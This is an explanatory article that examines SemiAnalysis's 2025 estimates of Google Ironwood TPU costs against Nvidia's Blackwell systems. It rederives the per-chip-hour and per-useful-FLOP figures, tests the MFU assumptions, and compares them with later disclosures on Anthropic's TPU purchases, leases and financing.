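# SemiAnalysis's "TPUv7: Google Takes a Swing at the King" and its estimates of TPU and Nvidia costs

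## What SemiAnalysis published and the terms it used

On 28 November 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis published "TPUv7: Google Takes a Swing at the King", a long article on how much cheaper Google's AI chips are than Nvidia's and what happens to Nvidia now that Google sells them. Google designs these chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), for training and running AI models. It started the programme in 2013, after working out that using AI at any scale would mean doubling its data centres. For most of the time since then, Google kept the chips in its own buildings, using them for its own products and, from 2018, renting them to customers through Google Cloud. Companies that wanted to own AI chips mostly bought them from Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) dominate the market.

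In *TPUv7* (2025), Patel, Xie, Nishball and nine co-authors wrote that Google's seventh-generation chip, Ironwood, nearly matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips on paper and costs far less to own. For Google itself, they put the cost per chip about 44% below that of Nvidia's GB200 system. They added that a skilled customer can use more of Ironwood's rated speed than of Nvidia's, which widens the gap. They reported that Google had begun selling the chips outright as well as renting them, starting with the AI company Anthropic. They also argued that the threat of TPUs alone was pushing down what Nvidia's customers pay. By their estimate, OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips without using any TPUs. That saving took the form of equity investment, which, as The Chip Letter's *TPU Mania* pointed out, is not quite the same as cash.

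Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which has grown since 2020 from a one-man venture into a team of analysts. *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, a profile by Abram Brown of The Information, called him a hybrid of media, tech and investing. SemiAnalysis says its newsletter has more than 284,000 readers a month. It also sells fourteen "institutional models" of chip shipments, data centres and costs to investors, cloud operators and chip companies. The cost estimates for Ironwood come from one of these models, an Excel workbook that SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model* describes as a separate purchase from the newsletter. Newsletter readers therefore get the results and some of the assumptions, but not the line-by-line calculations.

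The firm also has a commercial interest in the story. Patel and his co-authors remind readers that paying clients heard about the TPU orders months early and had time to trade on them, and they give the sales team's address. This interest is a reason to look for outside checks, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong, since clients who lose money on bad numbers would presumably stop paying. There are fewer independent checks than there might seem, because Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its own breakdown of data-centre costs, takes its server and network costs from SemiAnalysis's public estimates. Agreement between the two would therefore not be independent confirmation.

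The free part of the article runs to about 9,500 words and contains the Ironwood cost estimates. The paywalled part gives SemiAnalysis's views on Nvidia's long-term prospects and compares the next TPUs, TPUv8AX and TPUv8X, with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. Google later divided that TPU generation into two chips, as The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reported.

### Who makes a TPU and who runs it

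The core of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of simple processors that each do a short calculation and pass the data to the next one at regular intervals. The design dates from the 1970s and suits the multiplication of large matrices, which is most of the computation in a neural network. The first TPU reached Google's data centres in 2015 and could only run models that had already been trained. The second generation, introduced in 2017, could also train models.

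Google designs the chip with Broadcom, which does part of the later design work, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates it. Google buys the chips through Broadcom and pays Broadcom's margin. Nvidia's customers pay a wider margin, which Nvidia earns on the GPU and also on the processors, switches, network cards, memory and cables around it. Much of SemiAnalysis's cost argument depends on this difference.

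Outside customers can rent Ironwood chips from Google Cloud, which houses and runs them, or buy finished racks and supply their own building, electricity and technicians. Buying was a new option. When Google unveiled Ironwood in April 2025, The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) noted that Google did not sell TPUs or let anyone else do so. By September 2026, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, a SemiAnalysis follow-up by Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), treated purchase and rental as equally ordinary.

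### What a chip-hour costs, and to whom

Total cost of ownership, or TCO, is the full cost of owning and running a chip, which SemiAnalysis expresses in dollars per chip-hour. It covers the purchase price of the servers and network, financing, data centre space, and power. The model spreads the upfront costs over the chip's working life, so a shorter assumed life raises the hourly cost. Patel and his co-authors put the useful life of a GPU cluster at four to five years. If a chip runs continuously for five years, or about 43,800 hours, each $10,000 of purchase price adds about 23 cents an hour before financing. Over four years, it adds about 29 cents.

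In an earlier article on the economics of GPU clouds, SemiAnalysis said that hosting costs for AI servers are minor compared with the capital cost. An independent chip analyst concluded in xpu.pub's *Google Adds FP8 to Ironwood TPU; Can It Beat Blackwell?* that Ironwood draws about 1 kilowatt, roughly as much as Blackwell. If both are right, a large cost advantage for Ironwood must come mainly from what Google pays for the hardware, not from its electricity bill.

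The costs also differ by who bears them. Google's internal cost is the TCO of an Ironwood chip to Google, which includes Broadcom's margin but no profit for Google. The rental price is what a Google Cloud customer pays per chip-hour, including Google's profit. The purchaser's cost is the TCO for a customer that buys the racks and runs them itself. SemiAnalysis's glossary entry *Internal vs external TCO* groups renters and buyers together under "external TCO", although buyers carry the risk that the chip ages badly, which renters pay Google to take on.

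Costs differ widely between these bases. SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's TPU rental price at $1.60 per chip-hour in November 2025, and in 2026 it put Google's internal cost at about $1.03. For Nvidia's chips, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives $1.86 an hour for a very large cloud company that owns the system and $4.00 at retail. Comparing Google's internal cost with the GB200's retail price makes the GB200 look almost four times as expensive per hour, but customers can't get TPUs at Google's internal cost.

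### Peak speed and useful speed

Chip makers quote speed in FLOPs, floating-point operations per second. Peak FLOPs are a chip's theoretical maximum, calculated by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each performs per clock cycle and by the clock speed. The peak depends on the precision of the numbers used. FP8 stores each number in eight bits, while FP4 uses four, which is faster but less precise.

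Real workloads fall far short of a chip's peak FLOPs because chips wait for data from memory and for each other, and run into power limits. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of peak FLOPs that does useful work for the model, and effective FLOPs are peak FLOPs multiplied by MFU. Patel and his co-authors give 30% as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia GPUs. An Ironwood chip with a peak of 4,614 teraFLOPs (trillions of operations per second) would deliver about 1,384 effective teraFLOPs at that rate.

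SemiAnalysis also thinks Nvidia's peak figures are more inflated than Google's. Nvidia and AMD let a chip's clock speed vary with heat and power draw, then calculate peak performance from the highest speed the chip can reach, even if only for a moment. Google built TPUs mostly for itself and had less reason to inflate its figures. This explanation is plausible, but in 2025 outsiders had little public data to test it. The xpu.pub analyst complained that Google submitted only meagre results to MLPerf, the industry's shared benchmark.

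### Ironwood beside Blackwell

Most of the figures below come from the manufacturers. Those for Google's chip are from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and those for Blackwell (the GPU in the GB200) and Blackwell Ultra (the GPU in the GB300) are from Nvidia's chip comparison. The usable memory figures come from SemiAnalysis's GB200 page and its *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

| | Ironwood | GB200 | GB300 |
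|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP8 speed per chip (teraFLOPs) | 4,614 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Memory per chip | 192 GB | 192 GB (186 usable) | 288 GB (278 usable) |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 7.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Chips linked in one group | up to 9,216 | 72 | 72 |

"Dense" means that the figure excludes any speedup from sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic because the numbers involved are zeros. On its GB200 product page, Nvidia advertises 720 petaFLOPs of FP8 with sparsity for the 72-chip rack, or 10 petaFLOPs per chip. The dense figure is half that.

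Ironwood is about 8% behind the GB200 in both FP8 speed and memory bandwidth, which Patel and his co-authors round to 10%. The gap is larger at FP4. Ironwood has no native FP4, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, while Nvidia rates Blackwell at 10,000 dense FP4 teraFLOPs and Blackwell Ultra at 15,000, which is more than three times Ironwood's peak speed. The GB300 improves on the GB200 mainly in FP4 speed and memory capacity, and its FP8 speed is the same. A comparison of cost per FP8 FLOP therefore includes the price of the GB300's added features but not their benefit.

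### Cubes, pods and optical switches

SemiAnalysis has long seen the last row of the table as Google's real strength. In *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy*, Patel, Cozma and Wong (April 2023) argued that systems matter more than microarchitecture, because the design of the individual chip is only a fraction of the true cost of AI infrastructure. They said Google did better than Microsoft and Amazon because it planned chips, network and deployment together. They also accused Google of "disingenuous claims" about the performance of its chips. The 2025 article keeps the thesis and adds that the chip has now nearly caught up.

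Google puts 64 Ironwood chips in a rack and wires them as a cube, four chips along each edge. Every chip has six links, two along each axis. The eight chips in the middle of the cube connect to all their neighbours over copper. A chip on the surface has one, two or three optical links that leave the cube, depending on whether it sits on a face, an edge or a corner. With 16 chips on each of six faces, that makes 96 optical links per cube. If the cube is used alone, the links from each face connect to the opposite face, so every row of chips closes into a ring, an arrangement called a 3D torus.

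The optical links run through optical circuit switches, boxes of tiny mirrors that steer light from one fibre into another without converting it to an electrical signal. To build a 128-chip group, Google re-aims the mirrors on one axis so that links that looped back into the first cube run into a second one. The two cubes can be in different parts of the building. The largest pod has 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips, and its 13,824 optical links need 48 switches with 288 ports each. insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025) quotes Google's figure of 1.77 petabytes of shared memory for such a pod, compared with about 20 terabytes in Nvidia's GB300 rack.

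The common configurations that Google Cloud lists stop at 2,048 chips, and SemiAnalysis expects customers will rarely use all 9,216 for one job, because larger groups have failed parts more often. The mirrors help with this too, since they let Google swap a broken cube for a healthy one. The 2023 article estimated that without them, only 50% of a 2,000-chip training run would be productive, even if each host machine worked 99.9% of the time.

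Nvidia connects its chips through electronic switches. Inside a rack, any of the 72 GPUs can reach any other in one hop. Larger clusters add layers of switches, and each layer requires more cables and conversions between electrical and optical signals. SemiAnalysis considers the torus cheaper because it needs fewer switches and ports and has no links between switches, even though its optical parts cost somewhat more.

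The 2023 article has the most detailed arithmetic behind this. It compares networks for 4,096 chips of an older generation, with 48 optical switches for Google and about 568 InfiniBand switches for Nvidia. Each optical switch cost Google 3.2 to 3.5 times what a customer paid Nvidia for one of its switches, so Google's total was less than a third of the Nvidia customer's. But each optical switch cost 12.8 to 14 times as much to manufacture as one of Nvidia's, which makes Google's set 8% to 18% more expensive by that measure. Google's network matches or beats Nvidia's on manufacturing cost only when the extra optical transceivers in Nvidia's network are included. On these numbers, a good part of the network saving is Nvidia's profit margin, which Google doesn't pay.

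A group of 9,216 TPUs is also not equivalent to 128 GB200 groups of 72 chips. A torus can't guarantee full bandwidth between every pair of chips at once, and data for a distant chip has to pass through others on the way. SemiAnalysis attributes the GB200's lead in serving large mixture-of-experts models, which split their work among many specialised sub-networks on different chips, to its one-hop network.

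### November 2025

The article followed several pieces of good news for Google. Gemini 3, which Google had trained entirely on TPUs, had just come out to strong reviews. Anthropic and Google had announced in October that Anthropic would use up to one million TPUs, and Ironwood had become generally available to cloud customers in November. Then The Information reported that Google was pitching its chips to Meta and several large financial institutions for use in their own data centres. Nvidia's shares fell more than 2.5% on the news, according to Fortune (2025).

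Nvidia responded publicly in a post on X on 25 November. It said that it was delighted by Google's success, that it remained "a generation ahead of the industry", and that it had the only platform that runs every AI model everywhere. Windows Central quoted the rest of the post, in which Nvidia claimed "greater performance, versatility, and fungibility than ASICs". ASICs are chips designed for a narrow purpose, such as TPUs.

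Nvidia's 8% lead in FP8 speed is too small to count as a generation, although its case is stronger on FP4, and Ironwood reached customers about a year after Blackwell. Nvidia's point about versatility is also stronger. Patel and his co-authors concede that TPU software is harder to use and that Google keeps its best tools in-house. They expect the full benefit of TPUs to go to customers like Anthropic, which employs former Google compiler engineers. SemiAnalysis's case against Nvidia rests mostly on price, which Nvidia's post did not mention.

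## The cost model: dollars per chip-hour and per useful FLOP

SemiAnalysis bases its price argument on the estimated hourly cost of each chip divided by the useful computation the chip does in that hour. The hourly costs depend mostly on hardware prices, which the firm tracks for its paying clients. The estimate of useful computation depends largely on the assumption that Google and Anthropic get 40% of Ironwood's rated speed, while Nvidia's customers get 30% of their chips' rated speed.

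### The hourly estimates

Patel and colleagues estimated that an Ironwood chip, including its share of the optical network, costs Google about 44% less per hour than a GB200. Customers who rent the chip save less because Google adds a profit margin. Patel and colleagues estimated that renters save up to 30% compared with the GB200 and 41% compared with the GB300. They believed these savings reflect what Anthropic pays, which they estimated at $1.60 per chip-hour.

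The other hourly costs can be calculated from the $1.60. If that is 30% below the cost of a GB200, the GB200 costs about $2.29 an hour ($1.60 ÷ 0.70). If it is 41% below the cost of a GB300, the GB300 costs about $2.71 ($1.60 ÷ 0.59). Google's internal cost, 44% below the GB200's, is about $1.28. Because the percentages are rounded, each of these three figures could be off by a few cents.

On these numbers, Google keeps about 32 cents of every $1.60, or 20%, after financing costs. Patel and his co-authors thought this was a good deal for Google, with better operating margins than the large GPU cloud contracts they had seen. Only Oracle's contract with OpenAI came close. They also said that $1.60 was at the low end of the prices they had heard, and that they would expect "sweetheart pricing" for a customer that orders so many chips and helps Google improve them. Smaller customers should therefore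 expect to save less than 30%.

Some later accounts did not distinguish Google's saving from the customer's. ARPU's *Google's TPU and the New Economics of AI Deployment* gave a total cost about 40% below the GB200's and said this translates "directly to higher margins for AI operators". But 40% is close to Google's own saving, and an operator that rents its chips from Google would save at most 30%. The cloud vendor Spheron described the $1.60 as Anthropic's "negotiated" price, as if it were a contract term, but it is an analyst's estimate.

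Spheron's post lists Google's price for Trillium, the TPU generation before Ironwood, at about $2.70 per chip-hour, or $1.22 with a three-year commitment. That 55% discount makes $1.60 believable for a newer chip on one of the largest orders in the industry. Patel and his co-authors said that no major customer pays close to $2.70.

### Where the hourly saving comes from

*InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), the article introducing SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, says that the largest part of an AI chip's total cost of ownership is the hardware vendor's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs. Some vendors have margins of up to 75%, and at 75% the buyer pays four times what the hardware cost to make. Others have margins below 50%. Data centre rent and electricity typically make up less than 20% of the total cost of ownership.

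By SemiAnalysis's arithmetic, a 20% difference in energy efficiency changes the total cost by less than 4%. If rent and electricity make up a fifth of the GB200's hourly cost of $2.29, and Ironwood needs about the same amount of both, a 44% saving in total cost means that Google's hardware costs about 55% less than Nvidia's.

Google still pays Broadcom a margin that Patel and his co-authors agree is high, but mainly on the chip, the system's most expensive component. Nvidia earns its margin of roughly 75% on nearly everything in the rack.

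Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks this saving is mostly imaginary. In the April 2026 interview *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the founder of SemiAnalysis) suggested to him that a custom chip only has to be less than 70% worse than Nvidia's to be worthwhile, because Nvidia's customers are paying 70% margins. Huang replied that margins on custom chips are 65%, and asked, "What are you really saving?"

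On Huang's own figures, the buyer saves 14%. If two systems each cost $100 to make, the buyer pays $333 at a 70% margin and $286 at a 65% margin. The five-point difference in margin lowers the price by more than 5% because production costs are such a small part of the price. If Nvidia's margin is 75%, as SemiAnalysis estimates, its system sells for $400 and the saving is 29%.

Neither number is near 55%, so Huang would have a point if Broadcom earned 65% on the whole system. The saving is much larger if Broadcom earns that margin only on the chip. If the chip accounts for half of the $100 and Google gets the other half at cost, Google pays $143 for the chip and $50 for the rest, or $193 in total. That is 42% below Nvidia's price at a 70% margin and 52% below it at 75%. The even split is only an illustration, but it shows that how much of the system carries Broadcom's margin matters more than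 Huang's five points. Huang also gave no source for the 65%, and said that custom-chip margins were very good "from what I can tell".

A better objection to the 44% saving is that Google has costs Nvidia's customers don't. SemiAnalysis based the internal cost on what Google pays for TPU servers, which appears to leave out the engineers who design the chips and write their software. Nvidia pays for the same kind of work out of its margin. Google can spread the expense over a very large number of chips, so it may be small per chip-hour, but it would reduce the saving somewhat.

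### Cost per useful FLOP

To compare useful computation, SemiAnalysis adjusts the hourly cost for each chip's rated speed and for the share of that speed which does useful work:

cost per effective petaFLOP-hour = hourly cost ÷ (peak petaFLOPs × MFU)

The GB300 has a peak of 5.0 petaFLOPs at FP8, so at 30% MFU it delivers 1.5. At $2.71 an hour, it costs about $1.81 an hour per petaFLOP delivered. Ironwood has a peak of 4.6 petaFLOPs and delivers about 1.85 at 40% MFU. At $1.60 an hour, Anthropic pays about $0.87 per petaFLOP delivered, 52% less than for the GB300. At $1.28 an hour, Google's cost is about $0.69, or 62% less. Both percentages match the article's.

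The formula also gives the MFU at which Ironwood loses its cost advantage. Anthropic would pay as much per useful FLOP as the owner of a GB300 if its MFU on Ironwood fell to 19%. Google would break even at 15%, half the MFU that SemiAnalysis assumes for the GB300. Both customers could therefore program the chip fairly poorly without paying more per useful FLOP than a GB300 owner.

All four results match, which is good evidence that SemiAnalysis used this formula and these speeds. The dollar amounts all depend on the $1.60, and the match doesn't support them, because halving every hourly cost would leave the percentages unchanged.

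The 52% saving also depends on two choices that favour Ironwood, the higher MFU and the GB300 baseline. The GB300 costs about 19% more per hour than the GB200 and is no faster at FP8. The table shows the savings without these choices. Only the 62% and 52% figures are SemiAnalysis's, and the others come from putting different inputs into the formula.

| Saving per useful FLOP | Ironwood at 40% MFU, Nvidia at 30% | Both at 30% |
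|---|---|---|
| Google, against GB300 | 62% | 49% |
| Anthropic renting, against GB300 | 52% | 36% |
| Google, against GB200 | 54% | 39% |
| Anthropic renting, against GB200 | 43% | 24% |

With equal MFU and the cheaper Nvidia system, Anthropic's saving shrinks by more than half, to about a quarter of the cost. That is still a lot of money for a company that rents hundreds of thousands of chips.

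The results also depend on the number format. The GB300's peak at FP4, a format Ironwood lacks, is three times its FP8 peak, so at 30% MFU an effective petaFLOP-hour would cost about $0.60, compared with Anthropic's $0.87 on Ironwood at FP8. Nvidia would be clearly cheaper for any work where FP4 is accurate enough. Ibarra and colleagues concede Nvidia's lead at FP4 but point out that models served in FP4 lose some quality.

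FLOPs matter most for training. When a model generates text, the chip must read the model's weights from memory for each new token, so memory bandwidth usually limits how fast it runs. Anthropic pays about 22 cents an hour for each terabyte per second of bandwidth on Ironwood, compared with about 29 cents on the GB200 and 34 cents on the GB300. The savings are 24% and 36%, the same as in the right-hand column of the table, because Ironwood trails Nvidia by about 8% on both compute speed and bandwidth.

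This comparison doesn't depend on MFU, but it assumes that all the chips use the same share of their bandwidth. Patel and his co-authors think that TPUs use a larger share when they read blocks of 16 to 64 megabytes, about the size of one specialised sub-network in one layer of a mixture-of-experts model. If so, the saving is larger.

### Is 40% reasonable?

Patel and his co-authors report no measured MFU for Ironwood. They say Google could "potentially" reach 40%, and they believe Anthropic can. Their main reason is that Nvidia's rated speeds are harder to reach than Google's. In tests that only multiply matrices, with shapes chosen for maximum speed, Nvidia's Hopper chips reached about 80% of their rated peak and Blackwell reached somewhere in the 70s. AMD's MI300 series reached about 50% to 60%. The chips can't draw enough power to hold the clock speeds behind their ratings. Some testers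 get better numbers by filling the matrices with zeros, which takes less power because fewer transistors switch, but those results don't reflect real workloads.

These tests could explain the whole gap between 30% and 40%. If Blackwell can sustain at most 75% of its rated speed, an MFU of 30% is 40% of what the chip can do. Equally good programmers would reach an MFU of 40% on a chip that could sustain its full rating. However, SemiAnalysis gives no matching test for Ironwood. If Ironwood could sustain only 90% of its rating, equally good programmers would reach 36%, and Anthropic's saving compared with the GB300 would be 47% instead of 52%.

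The other reason is that Google and Anthropic have engineers who know TPUs well enough to write kernels (the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations) tailored to both the chip and their own models.

This is plausible, but it compares what expert engineers can get from Ironwood with a rule of thumb for Nvidia. Good engineers can tune Nvidia chips too. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia's own engineers often help AI labs run their models 50% faster, and sometimes two or three times faster. Huang was promoting Nvidia, and he didn't say how fast the models ran before. But if a 50% improvement raised Nvidia's MFU from 30% to 45%, Anthropic's saving at 40% MFU on Ironwood would fall to 28% against the GB300 and 15% against the GB200.

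Ironwood is also harder to use efficiently with some models. Its matrix unit is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, and the compiler fills any unused part with zeros. Ibarra and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose attention heads, the parts that relate each word to the others, are 128 numbers wide. Ironwood can therefore use at most half of its matrix unit for the two main attention calculations. The limit is a quarter for OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose heads are 64 numbers wide. GPUs lose almost nothing because they work on smaller blocks.

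These limits apply only to attention, so a model's overall MFU may fall less. A lab that designs its own models can also choose dimensions that fill the grid. The 40% figure is therefore much more believable for Google and Anthropic than for a company running someone else's model, and SemiAnalysis doesn't claim it for everyone.

Patel and his co-authors also link cheap computation to Anthropic's price cut of about 67% for its Claude Opus model in November 2025. The cut is weak evidence of Ironwood's cost advantage, because Google had only just made the chip generally available and Anthropic had trained the new model on several kinds of hardware.

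### The lower costs of 2026

By September 2026 SemiAnalysis had lowered its cost estimates for both TPUs and Nvidia chips. Ibarra and colleagues put Google's internal cost at $1.03 per chip-hour, about 20% below the $1.28 implied a year earlier. For Nvidia, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* lists what large cloud companies paid to own each chip as of July 2026.

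| Cost per chip-hour | November 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood, Google's internal cost | $1.28 (derived) | $1.03 |
| Ironwood, purchaser's cost | | $1.21 (derived) |
| Ironwood, Anthropic's rental price | $1.60 | |
| GB200 | $2.29 (derived) | $1.86 |
| GB300 | $2.71 (derived) | $2.31 |

Google's saving against the GB200 has therefore hardly changed, from 44% in 2025 to 45% on the newer figures, so the $1.03 isn't evidence that TPUs have gained on Nvidia.

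The drop may not mean that the hardware got cheaper either. SemiAnalysis reported that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, and that one-year rental contracts for Nvidia's older H100 had gone up 40% since October 2025. A change in the model's assumptions could lower all three costs. For example, spreading the purchase price over five years instead of four would reduce the hourly cost by about 16% if hardware is 80% of the total. That is close to the size of the drop, although SemiAnalysis may have changed something else, such as the type of buyer or the cost of borrowing.

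The purchaser's cost of $1.21 comes from a benchmark in which Ibarra and colleagues compared Ironwood with the B200, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia sells in eight-GPU servers. Ironwood produced 76.7% more tokens per dollar than the B200 at Google's internal cost and 50.4% more at the purchaser's cost. Both comparisons use the same speeds, so the purchaser's cost must be 1.767/1.504, or about 1.17, times Google's internal cost. Their B300 figures give the same result.

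A company that buys Ironwood chips pays about 17% more per hour than Google does, but 35% less than the owner of a GB200. Its hourly cost is almost the same as the $1.22 that SemiAnalysis lists for Nvidia's previous-generation H200. Per useful FLOP, the buyer pays 57% less than the owner of a GB300 under SemiAnalysis's assumptions about MFU, and 30% less than the owner of a GB200 at equal MFU.

Renters may benefit less. If Google still charged Anthropic $1.60, the hourly saving compared with owning a GB200 would be only 14%, and at equal MFU the saving per useful FLOP would be 7%. Google would keep 57 cents of every $1.60 instead of 32 cents. But a lab that rents GB200s also has to pay a cloud provider's profit, so if it doesn't want to own its chips, its saving from TPUs depends on the GB200 rental price.

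## The Anthropic deal and other TPU sales: estimates against disclosures

The $1.60 rental price comes from SemiAnalysis's reading of one deal, in which Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs. Patel and colleagues wrote that Broadcom would sell 400,000 Ironwood chips directly to Anthropic in finished racks, for about $10 billion. Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud, in a contract they estimated at $42 billion of remaining performance obligations (RPO). RPO, often called backlog, is contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned.

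The companies had confirmed much less than this. In October 2025 Google and Anthropic announced a deal worth tens of billions of dollars for up to one million chips and more than a gigawatt of capacity. Broadcom had mentioned a $10 billion order from an unnamed customer, and Google had reported a $49 billion rise in its cloud backlog for the third quarter. SemiAnalysis supplied the customer's name, the split between sold and rented chips, the $42 billion figure and the hourly price.

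On 11 December 2025, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, confirmed to investors that the $10 billion order was for Ironwood racks for Anthropic, which had since ordered another $11 billion worth for delivery in late 2026. The transcript on VectorShift does not include the number of chips. Google has disclosed less. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of the filings that mention Anthropic, found Google's side of the deal only as part of the company's total cloud backlog.

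### Buildings, rent and Google's guarantee

Anthropic also needed somewhere to put the racks it wasn't renting from Google. According to Patel and colleagues, it relies on Fluidstack, a cloud company, to install, cable, test and repair the machines. The buildings come from companies such as TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, cryptocurrency miners that already had large electricity supplies. Google was short of power itself, and can take up to three years to sign a contract with a new data centre supplier.

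Lenders had reason to be wary of such projects. A large data centre lease usually runs for 15 years or more and takes about eight years to pay back, but the chips are useful for only four or five. Lenders have to trust that the tenant will still be paying after the first chips are obsolete. Google therefore promised to step in if Fluidstack can't pay its rent. Patel and colleagues call this promise an off-balance-sheet "IOU" and say they had not seen one in this market before.

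Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five such sites for Anthropic, with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity and about $15.2 billion of debt. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, Fluidstack has a ten-year lease that it can extend twice, by five years each time. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Lenders charge 7.75% on the project's $3.2 billion of debt, so they evidently still see some risk.

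### The five-year check

SemiAnalysis's figures for the purchased chips come to $25,000 each ($10 billion ÷ 400,000), including a share of the rack, or $1.6 million for a rack of 64. The figures for the rented chips also fit together:

600,000 chips × $1.60 × 8,760 hours × 5 years = $42 billion

SemiAnalysis therefore seems to have assumed a five-year contract with every chip billed around the clock. The match doesn't confirm either the price or the contract value, because anyone can calculate one from the other. The nearest published number is Google's $49 billion backlog increase, and SemiAnalysis had to judge how much of it came from Anthropic.

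Other assumptions give different prices, and so change Anthropic's saving relative to SemiAnalysis's 2025 cost of $2.29 for a GB200. If the whole $49 billion was Anthropic's, the price would be $1.86 per chip-hour and the saving would be 19% instead of 30%. If the contract was worth $42 billion but ran for four years, the price would be $2.00 and the saving 13%. Over six years, the price would be $1.33 and the saving 42%. The savings per useful FLOP would also change.

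Anthropic's later disclosures don't settle the price. In November 2026 it amended its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is almost three times SemiAnalysis's $42 billion, but it covers all of Anthropic's commitments to Google a year later, after the companies had expanded their partnership.

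### From a sale to a lease

Patel and colleagues expected Anthropic to buy its 400,000 chips upfront. Tan also described the order as a "system sale" in which Broadcom was responsible for the whole rack, including parts that other companies make. But by mid-2026, Anthropic was leasing TPU racks from a company that investors had set up to own them.

According to Epoch AI, investors led by funds that Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion of debt to the new company, AI XPV Platform. The company uses the money to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems in about 16 stages, and Anthropic's lease payments over five years repay the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Most of the debt that Broadcom backs pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without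 this backing, which is repaid last, pays 8.5%.

Anthropic's accounts show the same preference for leasing. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). SemiAnalysis was therefore right that Anthropic would run TPUs outside Google's cloud, but "purchaser" is a loose term for a company that pays someone else's interest and lease charges.

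The financing gives a rough check on the $25,000. SemiAnalysis equated a million chips with a little over a gigawatt, and at that ratio the $34.5 billion of debt is about $34,500 per chip. The amount would be higher if each chip needs more power when its host machine, network and cooling are counted. The TeraWulf and Cipher sites together have 585 megawatts. If they held exactly the 400,000 chips, each chip would need almost 1.5 kilowatts, and the same debt would be about $50,000 per chip.

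At about 6% interest, roughly the average on this debt, repaying $34,500 per chip over five years costs 93 cents an hour. SemiAnalysis's 2026 purchaser's cost of $1.21 an hour would then leave a plausible 28 cents for the building, electricity and other costs. At $50,000 per chip, the lease alone would cost about $1.36 an hour, more than the entire $1.21. At $25,000, it would cost 68 cents, and the remaining 53 cents would be a much larger share than SemiAnalysis normally allows for rent and power, unless SemiAnalysis assumes a shorter life or a higher interest rate.

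So $25,000 looks low for what Anthropic's suppliers ended up charging, but this is weak evidence against the original estimate. Memory prices rose steeply after that estimate, the debt may pay for more than the racks, and some of the systems may contain newer chips.

Anthropic's contracts could settle whether the estimates are accurate, but the prices aren't public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had blacked out the prices per chip pod in the exhibits to its October 2026 S-1.

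### Broadcom's $42 billion

The notes in Rijo's title are convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of them from Anthropic as payment for quarterly fees on leased equipment, so Anthropic never receives the money in cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" as defined in the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. This $42 billion is unrelated to the $42 billion in SemiAnalysis's estimate.

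*Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reported that the notes could finance about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year lease of TPU capacity. The table separates the main sums, which can't simply be added because the filing's measures of commitments overlap, as Global Data Center Hub points out.

| Amount | What it is | Where it comes from |
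|---|---|---|
| $42 billion | Anthropic's rental of 600,000 chips from Google Cloud | SemiAnalysis's estimate, November 2025 |
| $121.3 billion | Minimum that Anthropic has committed to Google | Anthropic's amended S-1, November 2026 |
| $34.5 billion | Debt for buying over a gigawatt of TPU racks | Epoch AI, August 2026 |
| $125.2 billion | Anthropic's five-year lease of TPU capacity | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
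| $42 billion | Notes that Broadcom will accept as lease payments | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |

The $125.2 billion doesn't give a price per chip either. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs from 2027. Broadcom put this at about 3.5 gigawatts in a filing, on top of the gigawatt arriving in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. On its June earnings call, also transcribed by VectorShift, Broadcom said the April agreement covered five gigawatts. If the lease is for this capacity, it costs $7.2 billion per gigawatt per year at 3.5 gigawatts and $5 billion at five. Even if the capacity were known, the resulting price would be for Ironwood's successors.

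### Did OpenAI save 30%?

SemiAnalysis's estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% without using any TPUs depends on treating Nvidia's equity investment as a discount on its chips. Patel and colleagues think Nvidia fears losing its largest customers to Google and would rather invest in them than cut prices, because price cuts would reduce its gross margin and cause panic among shareholders.

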